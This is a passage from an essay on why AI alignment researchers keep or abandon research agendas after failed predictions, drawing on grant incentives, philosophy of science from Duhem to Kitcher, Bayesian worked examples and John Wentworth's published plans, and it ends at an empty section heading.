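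Employees of AI companies don't face this problem in the same way. Their salaries don't normally depend on renewing a grant, and a company can move a team to other work in a week. Most leading developers have safety teams, and companies pay for nearly all of the work on iterative alignment. If grants were the main thing that kept people on failing agendas, company researchers should abandon theirs more readily than grant-funded researchers do. They may not be free to choose what they work on next, although Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". A company also has its own reasons to continue an agenda. A method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use can remain commercially useful even after researchers stop believing that it would restrain a dangerous system.

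Many alignment researchers also work on more than one agenda. Arb Research lists James Chua and Owain Evans under both chain-of-thought monitoring and emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. It lists Leo Gao under monitoring and under efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks. If monitoring failed, all three would already have another area to work in. The reviewers add that emergent misalignment, though new, "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", so researchers who switch topics can soon publish again if the new topic is young enough that nobody has a head start.

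The career argument is therefore strongest for people outside companies who work on one agenda and depend on one grant. The hypothetical group of eight fits that description well, but much of the field does not.

### A worked example

The researcher in the previous section's example had a 1/12 chance of a breakthrough over the next two years if she stayed on her agenda and a 1/4 chance if she moved to a new one. She kept her funding either way.

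Suppose a researcher has a 90% chance of getting her current grant renewed if she stays with her agenda, because she can promise her funder steady papers. If she abandons the agenda, she has to apply for a new grant and has a 50% chance of getting it. Without a grant, she stops doing research.

The field's goal is breakthroughs. The probability of one is 0.9 × 1/12 = 7.5% if she stays and 0.5 × 1/4 = 12.5% if she leaves. Leaving would therefore be better for the field, even though she might not get the money.

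She would like a breakthrough too, but she needs to be paid. Suppose she values two years of paid research at 100 points whatever comes of them, a breakthrough at 100 more, and having no grant at zero. Staying is then worth 0.9 × (100 + 100/12) = 97.5 points and leaving is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100/4) = 62.5, so she stays.

If a funder offered her a bridging grant that guaranteed two years of pay on the new agenda, her chance of funding after leaving would rise from 50% to 100%, with the other numbers unchanged.

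| Choice | Chance of funding | Chance of a breakthrough | Value to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 90% | 7.5% | 97.5 |
| Leave and apply for a grant | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5 |
| Leave with a bridging grant | 100% | 25% | 125 |

With the guarantee, she leaves, though her opinion of the old agenda and her character are the same in all three rows. She would be better off leaving even without a full guarantee, as long as her chance of funding was above 78%.

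By the same rough numbers, staying is worth 35 points more to her than leaving if she has no bridging grant. If she had publicly promised to leave, self-interest would lead her to keep the promise only if breaking it left her more than 35 points worse off, which is about a third of the value of two years' paid work. Mild embarrassment on a forum is unlikely to do that, but an agreement to return the unspent part of a grant, like the one the invented group made, might.

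The result depends on what happens if she gets no grant. Many alignment researchers could get a well-paid job in the wider AI industry. If she valued such a job at more than 87.5 points, abandoning her agenda would be the better choice even without a guarantee, because failing to get the new grant would hurt her much less. An engineer with offers from several companies may be in that position. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and wants to spend her life preventing it, might value the same job at close to zero.

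Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK government's research agency ARIA, shows what can happen when funding doesn't depend on the original plan. It set out to build a prototype of a "guardian" AI that would check mathematically whether another system's actions were safe. In November 2025, after AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, the programme dropped the prototype and turned to making verification tools for others to use. This is only one case, and the programme still involves mathematical proof, but nobody had to secure a new programme to make the change.

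### When changing course pays

The career argument assumes that research communities punish people who change direction. In a field that moves fast enough, they may do the opposite.

Bao and colleagues studied machine learning before and after 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin and set off the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the leading conferences in the decade before. Those who stuck closely to their earlier work published more papers. But from about 2013, the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the more impact their papers had. Scientists who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to adapt.

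This is almost the reverse of the pivot penalty. A plausible reason is that expertise, which normally holds its value, lost it within a few years in this case, so staying with the same work no longer protected anyone. Alignment research depends on AI systems that change just as quickly, which suggests that alignment researchers should also do well by changing direction.

Machine-learning researchers in 2013 could see what to move to, and the many others moving there would soon cite them. An alignment agenda, however, can fail without any rival succeeding. The people who left would then have no growing field to join, so the deep learning example would be little evidence of their prospects. Bao and colleagues also limit their claims to fast shifts in fields organised around conferences, and they measured impact by citations, which researchers can gain by being early to a popular topic whether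 or not it deserves its popularity.

Even in machine learning, some rewards for moving came later than others. Conferences took up the new work quickly, but Bao and colleagues expect funders in general to lag because their panels and grant cycles change slowly. A scientist could therefore gain readers but lose a grant by moving. Those who moved also published fewer papers, so a committee that counted papers would have rated them lower in the same years that their work was having more effect.

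Alignment researchers may also earn praise for abandoning an agenda. They publish much of their work on open forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many readers regard admitting a mistake in public as a virtue. MIRI's advice to ditch a failed belief and move on comes from the same culture. If a well-argued explanation for leaving an agenda earns its author a reputation for honesty, leaving might harm a career less than the pivot penalty suggests, or even help it.

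Forum readers' approval of a confession would help most if funders shared it. A reader risks nothing by upvoting the confession, whereas a funder has to decide whether to trust the same person with another two years of salary. In experiments by Dorison and colleagues, observers gave more money to people who persisted. Forum readers and alignment funders may both differ from those observers, but a post's high score is evidence only about the readers. Praise is also worth more to somebody with a permanent job, who doesn't need it to lead to a grant.

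Most of the machine-learning scientists kept a moderate overlap with their old work, which let them go on publishing while they learned something new. The members of the chain-of-thought group would probably be tempted to do the same. They could apply their monitoring methods to a neighbouring topic, keep two of the old projects running for the sake of the student and the grant, and call the result a new direction. That might be a sensible career move for most of them, but the group promised that all eight would be doing other work by December.

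## The case that keeping an agenda after a failed prediction can be rational

Some researchers who stay on an agenda after a failed prediction may be right to do so, though sunk costs and career worries would explain why others stay when they ought to leave. A prediction can fail because the agenda's core is wrong or because a much less important assumption, needed to run the test, is wrong, and researchers can't tell from the result which it was.

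Suppose the chain-of-thought group's coverage scores come back low in June 2028. Leading models may have stopped doing their hard reasoning in readable text, which would seriously threaten the agenda. But the grading model may have marked a terse new style too harshly, or the 200 problems may have become so easy that the latest models barely need to write anything down. In either of those cases, the agenda would be about as promising as it was before the test. The group has still promised to leave, but a member could rationally think the work has a future.

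### What a failed prediction refutes

The classic statement of this problem comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote in the early twentieth century. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, points out that a physicist never gets a prediction out of one hypothesis alone. If C is the core, A the auxiliary hypotheses and O the observation they predict, a failed test supports only this argument:

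1. If C and A are both true, O will happen.
2. O does not happen.
3. Therefore C and A are not both true.

The core could be false, or an auxiliary, or both.

Duhem's best example is Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles. Combined with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured both speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected it to settle the matter. Duhem replied that the result showed only that Newton's system contained an error somewhere, and that physicists who cared enough could probably have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the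 watch apart and check each piece.

Instruments make a failed prediction even harder to interpret, because anyone who reads one relies on a theory of how it works. The chain-of-thought group's instrument is an AI model that grades the writing of other AI models, and nobody understands it nearly as well as physicists understand a thermometer.

A researcher can logically keep the core and blame an auxiliary, but she then has to find a workable replacement for the auxiliary, and there may not be one. Duhem himself insisted that a position can be logically consistent without being sensible. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years by adding one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that Biot could have held out longer without breaking any rule of logic, but that he would have lacked good sense.

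Good sense is a vague standard, and Duhem, who did the most to show that persisting can be reasonable, admitted that both sides of a dispute can claim it. He also thought that nothing delays the right decision more than the vanity of a physicist who is too lenient towards his own system, which is close to the identity argument.

### Lakatos's standard

Karl Popper had argued that scientists should propose theories that an observation could refute, and should not rescue a refuted theory with excuses invented for the purpose. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that great scientists had often ignored this advice and had been right to. He set out his own account in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a 1970 essay in the volume *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

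One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) is Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but the shift was too small for earlier telescopes, and astronomers did not detect it until 1838. By then they had long accepted that the Earth moves.

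Lakatos proposed that scientists should judge a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories that share a core, rather than a single theory. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers in the programme follow a rule to change something in the belt instead of blaming the core. They also have a rough plan for which complications to deal with next. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed Sun, which he knew was wrong, then let the Sun move, added more planets and gave them all a size. He would have learned very little from a mismatch between the early versions and the sky, because he already meant to replace them.

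By itself, the rule against blaming the core would let people defend anything, so Lakatos added a test for the revisions. A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some fact that people would not have expected from what they already knew. It is *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it was both, and degenerating if it was not. Every revision had to predict something new, but the predictions only had to succeed "every now and then".

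His example of a programme that survived a great many failures began in 1815, when William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and set about improving the methods of purification, which meant overturning a good deal of accepted chemistry. In 1860 Jean Stas lost patience and declared the theory to be without foundation, while Jean Charles de Marignac answered that the experiments might still be at fault. The real culprit was an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to question, which was that chemists can always separate two different pure elements by chemical means. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions. Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists sorted this out about a century after Prout. (Lakatos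 admitted in a footnote that he had tidied up the history. Prout himself denied that there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36.)

Lakatos tells this as a success for persistence, but it's an odd one. By his own account, the answer was a side effect of work in a distant programme, and Prout's followers never thought of building the machines that could have separated the two kinds of atom. Stas abandoned a core that had a lot of truth in it, and as far as anyone can tell he lost nothing. A young chemist who stayed in 1860 would have spent a whole career without finding out what was wrong. So even a researcher who is right about the core may have good reason to leave if nobody working on the agenda has the means to find the faulty auxiliary.

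### Neptune and Vulcan

Lakatos also tells a story about an imaginary astronomer whose newly found planet strays from the path that Newton's laws predict. The astronomer supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. No telescope finds the second planet, so he supposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no dust, so he supposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Any of these discoveries would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, but the astronomer never has to abandon the theory when he fails to make one.

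Real astronomers made the first of these moves twice. By the 1840s Uranus was clearly straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravitation, dropped the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of every planet large enough to noticeably affect Uranus's orbit, and calculated where another planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within about a degree of the predicted position.

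Mercury's orbit also departed from what Newton's laws predicted. Its closest point to the Sun moves round slightly faster than those laws allow, by roughly a hundredth of a degree per century. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, or a group of small bodies, was circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported that he had already seen such a planet cross the face of the Sun, and it was soon named Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, and some believed they had found it, but nobody could confirm a sighting, and we now know that Vulcan does not exist. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in the core, Newton's laws themselves.

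Le Verrier used the same reasoning to propose Vulcan in 1859 as he had to predict Neptune, and if anything he had better grounds the second time, because the reasoning had already worked once. Nobody could have told from the argument alone which rescue would succeed. But astronomers could work out from his proposals where to look, and after twenty years of looking for Vulcan they had much less reason to believe in it than Le Verrier had at the start.

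Astronomers did not abandon Newton's theory when they failed to find the predicted planet Vulcan, and Lakatos thought they were right. They had no better theory, and Newton's laws still gave excellent predictions for almost everything else in the solar system. An alignment agenda with a false core may not remain useful in this way. If models stop reasoning in text, a tool that reads their text becomes unusable for most purposes.

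Lakatos held that the objective reason to reject a programme is a rival that explains its successes and also goes further. Ian Hacking took him to mean that nobody should abandon a theory until a better one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on this reading, because Lakatos seems to have been happy for people to give up Marxism, which he considered a degenerating programme, without a rival theory of where capitalism was heading. This matters for alignment because an agenda can fail before anyone has found a better one. But a researcher who leaves can work on something else without first finding another answer to the same question.

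### Feyerabend's objection

In the same volume, Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards are a "verbal ornament" with no practical force unless they come with a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. But any limit would be open to the complaint Lakatos had made against instant refutation: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

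Lakatos wrote in his 1970 essay that a defeated programme has lost the war if it makes no comeback after "sustained effort". He did not say how long that effort should last, and he thought talented people could keep a losing programme going for a very long time.

Lakatos gave a fuller reply in 1971, in *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, where he separated judging a programme from advising scientists what to do about it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as a gambler may rationally back a long shot, so long as he is honest about how badly it is doing. But others don't have to help him, so journal editors can reject his papers and foundations can refuse to fund him.

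With this concession, Lakatos's standard no longer tells any individual to leave, which is more or less what Feyerabend had said. It still makes a useful demand for honesty. A member of the chain-of-thought group would meet it if she said in June 2028 that the agenda had done badly, that she put its chances at one in five and that she was staying anyway. She would still be breaking the group's promise. A member who insisted that the scores had never counted might fail to meet Lakatos's standard.

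The advice to funders is riskier than it sounds. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach published a paper comparing two research programmes on why groups differ in average IQ. He judged that the programme looking for environmental causes was degenerating compared with its rival, which looked for hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme took the lead, so foundations that had followed Urbach's verdict would have stopped funding the more successful programme.

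An advance commitment includes the time limit that Feyerabend said was missing. The group chose June 2028 as its own deadline, so it doesn't need a theory of scientific rationality to answer his question about waiting a little longer. Waiting uses eight people's time, and the group decided beforehand how much of that time it was prepared to risk.

### Believing in an agenda and working on it

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Lakatos and Feyerabend had mostly written as though scientists had only one choice, whether to keep a programme or reject it. Laudan thought scientists should accept whichever body of theory had solved the most important problems overall, but could reasonably pursue another if it was solving problems faster. Otherwise nobody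 would work on new ideas, since every new idea starts with a poor record.

A researcher can stop believing that chain-of-thought monitoring will work and still have a good reason to study it. She can also believe in it and leave because enough other people are already working on it. Evidence about whether an agenda's assumptions are true bears on acceptance, or whether to believe them, while a promise to leave concerns pursuit, or whether to keep working on the agenda. A researcher who says that the failed test hasn't changed her mind about the agenda's core assumptions has therefore not yet addressed whether she should keep working on it.

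Laudan's distinction offers limited support for staying with a failing agenda. His reason for pursuing an idea with a poor record was that it was making rapid progress, as a promising new idea does. An agenda that was doing well in 2025 and has just failed its main test has a respectable record but a falling rate of progress, so on this criterion researchers should be looking for alternatives.

### Why a field may want a few people to stay

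Lakatos allowed in another footnote that it can be useful if a few scientists stay with a programme until it can produce nothing more. Philip Kitcher developed this idea in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which argues that the best distribution of a community's researchers across approaches can differ from the one that results if each researcher picks the most promising approach.

A simple example shows why keeping an agenda after a failed prediction can be rational. Eight researchers can each work on agenda A, whose core has a 60% chance of being sound, or agenda B, which has just failed a test and whose core has a 30% chance, independent of A's. On a sound agenda, each researcher has a 50% chance of a breakthrough, independently of the others. On an unsound one, nobody succeeds. A researcher who considers only her own prospects will choose A, where her chance of a breakthrough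 is 30% instead of 15%. If all eight choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. With five on A and three on B, it is about 69%. The last three researchers add almost nothing to A because, if A is sound, the other five will very probably make a breakthrough without them.

The size of the benefit depends on how bad the failure was. If B's chance had dropped to 5%, the best arrangement would leave two people on B, and the gain over putting everyone on A would be less than one percentage point.

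Kitcher also observed that scientists with unworthy motives can end up well distributed across approaches. Someone who mainly wants credit has a reason to prefer the less crowded approach, where fewer people would share the credit. By the same logic, a founder who stays on agenda B out of pride may be helping the field. But pride can keep too many people on an agenda, and so can funding that goes to whoever promises steady results on an established topic.

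Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion with computer simulations in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each one tries the method that looks better so far, then revises that judgment after seeing some of the others' results. If they all see every result, early bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities do better if their members see fewer of each other's results or start out stubborn. But Zollman found that combining the two was harmful because the scientists then took far too long to agree.

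His historical example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and were right. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, so the prediction failed because of an auxiliary assumption about the stain. If a few people had kept testing the idea with other stains, doctors might have had a cure for most ulcers decades sooner.

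The scientists in the simulation report their results honestly and agree on what counts as success, which alignment researchers often don't do. Both arguments also give reasons for some people to stay, but neither shows which people should. All eight members of the chain-of-thought group could say that the field needs somebody to keep working on monitoring, but that need doesn't justify all eight staying. Someone outside the group who never promised to leave could do the work just as well.

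### How far one failure should move a researcher

Bayes' rule can put numbers on Duhem's problem. Suppose a researcher thinks that an agenda's core has a 0.7 chance of being true. To test it, she needs an auxiliary hypothesis, independent of the core, which she gives a 0.5 chance of being true. A certain bad result cannot happen if both are true, but has a 0.8 chance of happening if either is false. She runs the test and gets the bad result.

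- If the core is true, the bad result can happen only if the auxiliary is false. The chance of that result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- If the core is false, the chance is 0.8.
- Weighted by how likely the core was to begin with, these come to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- The chance that the core is true is now 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 0.54.

A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply the odds on the core by the chance that the auxiliary was false. The odds started at 7 to 3, and multiplying by 0.5 makes them 7 to 6. The 0.8 cancels out, so it doesn't matter how likely the bad result was if a hypothesis was false, provided that it was equally likely whichever one was false.

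The researcher blames the auxiliary assumption, replaces it with another that also has a 0.5 chance of being true, and runs a second test. If that test fails too, the odds drop to 7 to 12, and after a third failure they drop to 7 to 24. If she had been 90% sure of the auxiliary assumption, a single failure would have lowered the odds slightly more than all three did together.

| Result | Chance that the core is true |
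|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.70 |
| One failure, auxiliary at 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Two failures, each with a fresh auxiliary at 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Three failures, each with a fresh auxiliary at 0.5 | 0.23 |
| One failure, auxiliary at 0.9 | 0.19 |

In the same calculation, one failure lowers the probability of the weak auxiliary from 0.5 to 0.23, so the researcher is right to suspect it more than the core. The probability of the strong auxiliary falls only from 0.9 to 0.73, so the core deserves most of the blame. Duhem made this point without the arithmetic when he wrote that a physicist who blames one particular hypothesis is trusting all the others, and that the conclusion is only as sound as his trust in them.

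Successes can matter far more than failures. Suppose that after the first failure, the researcher gives the core a probability of 0.54 and her new auxiliary 0.5, and the auxiliary leads her to predict something that would otherwise have only a 5% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the core falls to 0.37, as before. If it does, the core rises to 0.92. Galle's observation of Neptune did roughly this for Newton's theory, which helps explain why Lakatos accepted so many failures for an occasional surprising success.

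A trigger therefore gives a strong reason to abandon an agenda only if the auxiliary assumptions were secure before the test. If the chain-of-thought group had never checked its grading model against human readers, low scores in 2028 would be weak evidence against the core claim. The members would be right to say so, though they would also have written a poor trigger. Assumptions that are each fairly secure can also be much less secure together. If three independent auxiliaries each have a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only 0.73. A failed prediction then lowers confidence in the core claim from 0.7 to 0.39, compared with 0.19 if the chance that all three hold were 0.9. To reach that 0.9, the group would need to be about 97% sure of each auxiliary.

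The calculation is also easy to abuse. A researcher who was 90% confident in the grading model in 2026 may come to believe in 2028, with her job at stake, that she always doubted it. Lowering that confidence to 0.5 raises her confidence in the core from 0.19 to 0.54. Nobody can detect the change unless she recorded her original estimate, so a careful group would publish its confidence in each auxiliary along with the trigger. Even an honest estimate does not settle what she should do, because a core at 0.23 may be worth two more years of work if every alternative is worse.

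### Patience in a young field with a deadline

The examples that favour patience come from sciences in which researchers could wait. Astronomers took almost three centuries to detect the shift in the stars, chemists took about one to explain chlorine's atomic weight, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit 56 years after Le Verrier announced the anomaly. Lakatos thought that people can usually recognise a decisive experiment only in hindsight, often decades later. Alignment researchers may not have that long, since Google DeepMind's safety researchers consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030.

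Alignment also has no paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense of a framework that nearly everyone in a field shares, but that isn't necessarily a problem. According to *Lecture 14* (2020), from a university course on the nature of science, the philosophers Lakatos and Laudan kept something like Kuhn's paradigms without requiring one of them to dominate a field. Lakatos thought competition between programmes was normal and healthy, and 70 agendas probably would not have alarmed him.

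Lakatos might have worried about what some alignment agendas consist of. He reserved the term "mature science" for programmes that, like Newton's, anticipate their difficulties and have a plan for meeting them. He called the rest a "patched up pattern of trial and error", even if they produced an occasional correct prediction. Anthropic's "bumpers" proposal is openly trial and error, which may be sensible when theory is weak, but its defenders can't cite his patience with Newton's programme to support it. But Lakatos also wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, which favours most alignment agendas because they are only a few years old.

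A more practical problem is that a young field's auxiliary assumptions are weak. Chemists in 1860 at least agreed on how to weigh things, but alignment researchers often disagree about whether a given test measures what it is meant to, so a failed prediction leaves much doubt about what went wrong. MIRI, for example, was uncertain why its own project failed. A researcher with such doubts is often justified in staying after one failure. But if each test takes a year and relies on an auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.5, she needs three years to learn what she could have learned from one good test in a year. With a deadline in 2030, she may gain more from securing the auxiliary assumptions first, by checking a grading model or agreeing on a measure, than from running another inconclusive test of the core.

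A deadline doesn't always favour leaving, either. In the earlier example, the researcher with three fruitless years behind her had two years left. She had a 1/12 chance of success if she stayed and a 1/4 chance if she switched and spent the first year learning. If she had only one year left, learning would take all of it, so her chance would be zero if she switched and 1/9 × 1/2, or about 6%, if she stayed. She should leave while there is time to become useful somewhere else, and after that she should stay, even though the agenda looks no better than it did. Lakatos's kind of patience sacrifices the most chance of success early on, when researchers feel the least pressure to give it up.

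Most alignment agendas also have very few researchers. The eight members of the chain-of-thought group could well be most of the people who can do their kind of work. If they all kept their promise and left in December 2028, there might be nobody left in the field who could notice that the grading model had been at fault. The field could reduce this risk by paying one or two outsiders to learn the methods before the test, which would cost far less than keeping all eight in place.

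If the reasons that Kitcher and Zollman give explain why people stay on failed agendas, most researchers should leave after a serious failure, and the few who remain should be willing to say that the agenda is unlikely to succeed. If nearly everyone stays and gives the agenda about the same chance of success as before the test, the division of labour does not explain why they stay.

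## The case that such commitments are seldom made rather than seldom kept

The three explanations so far all assume that researchers promise to abandon an agenda under certain conditions, then stay when those conditions are met. A fourth view is that this rarely happens because alignment researchers rarely make such promises. A researcher who carries on after a bad result may be stubborn, but she hasn't broken a commitment if she never said what would change her mind.

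### The missing count

The claim that researchers rarely honour their commitments is about the number of commitments kept as a share of the number that fell due. There is no known count of either. Suppose an observer can name two groups that left an agenda when they had said they would. The field has kept all its commitments if only those two ever fell due, but just 4% of them if fifty did, and the observer would have seen the same two departures in both cases.

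To count these commitments properly, someone would have to search papers, forum posts, talks and grant applications for statements about what would count as failure, decide which were firm enough to include, and find out whether each one's conditions had been met. The last step could be the hardest, because a group that has lost interest in its own test is unlikely to run it.

The cases people happen to hear about are a poor guide to how often researchers keep these promises. Suppose ten promises fall due, and researchers keep five and break five. If four of the five groups that leave write about it, while outsiders notice only one of the five that stay, the public record shows four kept promises and one broken one, a rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. The error could just as easily go the other way, if critics publicise broken promises and nobody mentions the groups that moved on. When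 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2025, a long-standing critic of interpretability thanked the author for writing it up and remarked that most people pivot quietly. He gave no figures, but if he is right, most exits leave no public trace, whether or not anybody had promised them.

### What published agendas say about failure

Published agendas do discuss failure. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, Korbak and colleagues and the defenders of "bumpers" all say what their work depends on, so a reader can work out how it could fail. But a researcher can't break that kind of statement by staying. (AI companies have made firmer pledges about what they will do if their models become dangerous, but those pledges concern the models and not research agendas.)

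One clear example would show that advance commitments to abandon an agenda exist, but failing to find any is much weaker evidence that they are rare. Suppose a reader picks ten of the field's roughly 70 agendas at random and finds no such commitment. If 16 of the 70 contained one, the reader would still miss all 16 about 6% of the time. The sample would rule out half the field making these commitments, but it couldn't distinguish well between none of the agendas containing one and a seventh of them doing so. The agendas described here are also not a random sample. They come from people who write unusually openly about their plans, so they probably make advance commitments look more common than they are.

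A search of published work also misses private commitments. A team might have agreed internally to drop a method if it failed a certain test, or a funder might have put a similar condition in a grant agreement. Those involved could treat either as binding, but when the team kept the commitment, outsiders would see only a change of direction.

Some indirect evidence suggests that public commitments to abandon an agenda are rare. One reviewer of Wentworth (2022), *The Plan − 2022 Update*, praised it simply because a researcher was working full-time on one approach and reflecting on it in public each year, which the reviewer called "sorely lacking". Reviewing an agenda each year is a smaller commitment than promising to abandon it, so if even reviews are unusual, such promises are probably rarer. However, this is one reader's impression from 2022 or soon after.

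If commitments are rare, the earlier explanations could still be part of the reason. A founder whose identity depends on an agenda has little desire to write down the conditions for ending it, and a researcher who needs her grant renewed may not want to give the funder a reason to refuse. "Seldom made" and "seldom kept" are not entirely separate theories, because the same pride or dependence on a grant could stop one researcher from making a promise and lead another to break hers. The difference matters when someone wants to accuse a researcher of bad faith, since only the second researcher has broken a promise.

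### Wentworth's threshold of 18 to 24 months

John Wentworth came closer than most to stating a numerical trigger. His post *The Plan*, dated 10 December 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021), sets out his research priorities. He thought alignment researchers were confused about basic matters, such as what makes something an agent with goals, and that resolving this confusion was the most valuable thing they could do. The next step would be to build an AI that learns human values. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, even though his median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was only 10 to 15 years away.

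Wentworth wrote that this estimate would have to fall to "around 18-24 months" before he thought a major change of strategy was due. He based the figure on how long it would take to assemble the best available alignment scheme from whatever researchers understood by then. He expected this to take less than a year, and added time for overruns and repeated attempts.

He also said that if he found out AGI was two years away, he would probably spend a few more months speeding up his algorithms for finding abstractions, and then mainly apply them to interpretability. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters about a system and drops the rest. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules.

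Wentworth's statement has a trigger and an action, like the commitment of the invented chain-of-thought group, but it has no judge and no date for checking, and he loses nothing if he ignores it. He was explaining his reasoning, and "I'd probably" is a forecast of his behaviour, not a promise. The trigger also doesn't depend on whether the agenda is failing. Time could run out while the theory was going very well, and he would then use what he had learned instead of abandoning it.

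The threshold is also less exact than it looks. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that his expectations had split into two cases. If people were too excited about the newest reasoning models, which was his median guess, AGI was probably about ten years away. If they weren't, he expected AI that could improve itself in two to three years. His median guess was far from meeting the threshold, but the shorter estimate in the other case, two years, was already at the top of his 18-to-24-month range. He didn't say in his original statement how to apply the threshold to a split forecast. Suppose another researcher gives a 55% chance to ten years and a 45% chance to 18 months, so her median is ten years. If she moves just ten percentage points from the first case to the second, a change nobody else can check, her median drops to 18 months and meets the threshold.

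A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth wrote that the plan had not changed much in recent years. If time was short, he and his collaborator would have to hand some of the research to AI systems, but human understanding would still limit progress, because somebody has to tell good research from plausible rubbish. They therefore mostly planned to stay with the foundations "until very late in the game". That could be the same policy as in 2021, since 18 months before AGI is late by most standards. But the update gives no number, so it is harder to hold him to the policy than before.

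### Failed predictions that were never triggers

Wentworth also made several dated predictions about his research, and some failed. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. In the December 2022 update he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher had each tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. A similar experiment on a network that generates images had gone well. He had also spent much of the year on conferences and training other people.

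In the same update, he noted that his theory was progressing faster than he had expected and its application more slowly. He called this a potential red flag, because it might mean that the theory was losing touch with reality, but the differences were small enough that he wasn't too worried "yet". That remark could have become a good trigger if he had said how large the gap between theory and practice could get, and by when, before he would start to worry. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his collaborator spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. The editor did not work very well, and they later considered the project a pretty major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it.

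His most important forecast, made in 2021, was that within about five years alignment research would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having an agreed set of problems and tools. A year later he thought he could already see the outline, and he gave a 40% chance that within another one to two years the field would mostly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a field-wide shift. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and planned to do more of the work with his collaborator.

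Wentworth did not leave his agenda after any of these disappointments, and he had never said that he would. They are known because he reported all of them himself. He deserves more credit than a researcher who published no dates and so had fewer disappointments on record.

Wentworth had a reason for staying with his agenda that didn't depend on any single prediction. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he argues that in a field where surprises are certain, a researcher should not try to make one plan come true. She should consider many possible plans and work on an obstacle that most of them share, which he calls a robust bottleneck. His example is an engineer in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials before anyone knows how. The engineer would do well to make prototypes quickly and find ways to see the electric fields inside them, since both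 would help with almost any design. Wentworth thought the bottleneck for alignment was understanding abstraction. So when he decided that human values might not be the best first target for an AI, he asked himself whether he had to "ditch my whole research agenda" and concluded that he didn't, because the new target needed the same work.

This is sensible planning, but it leaves very little that could count as a trigger. If the agenda supports ten plans and one fails, nine remain. To put the agenda at risk, a critic would have to show that most workable plans don't need a theory of abstraction. Wentworth did tell outsiders to expect researchers on other agendas to arrive at the same problem over time. In 2022 he thought two prominent theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had done so. He didn't say how few such cases, over how many years, would show that he was wrong.

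Without an agreed measure, people can judge the same progress very differently. In a comment on the 2025 update, one reader argued that Wentworth's advance looked small given how close he had said he was, and that he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. Wentworth described his main result of 2023 and 2024 as a major foothold, and neither could point to a threshold that would settle the disagreement.

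### What DeepMind's interpretability team tested

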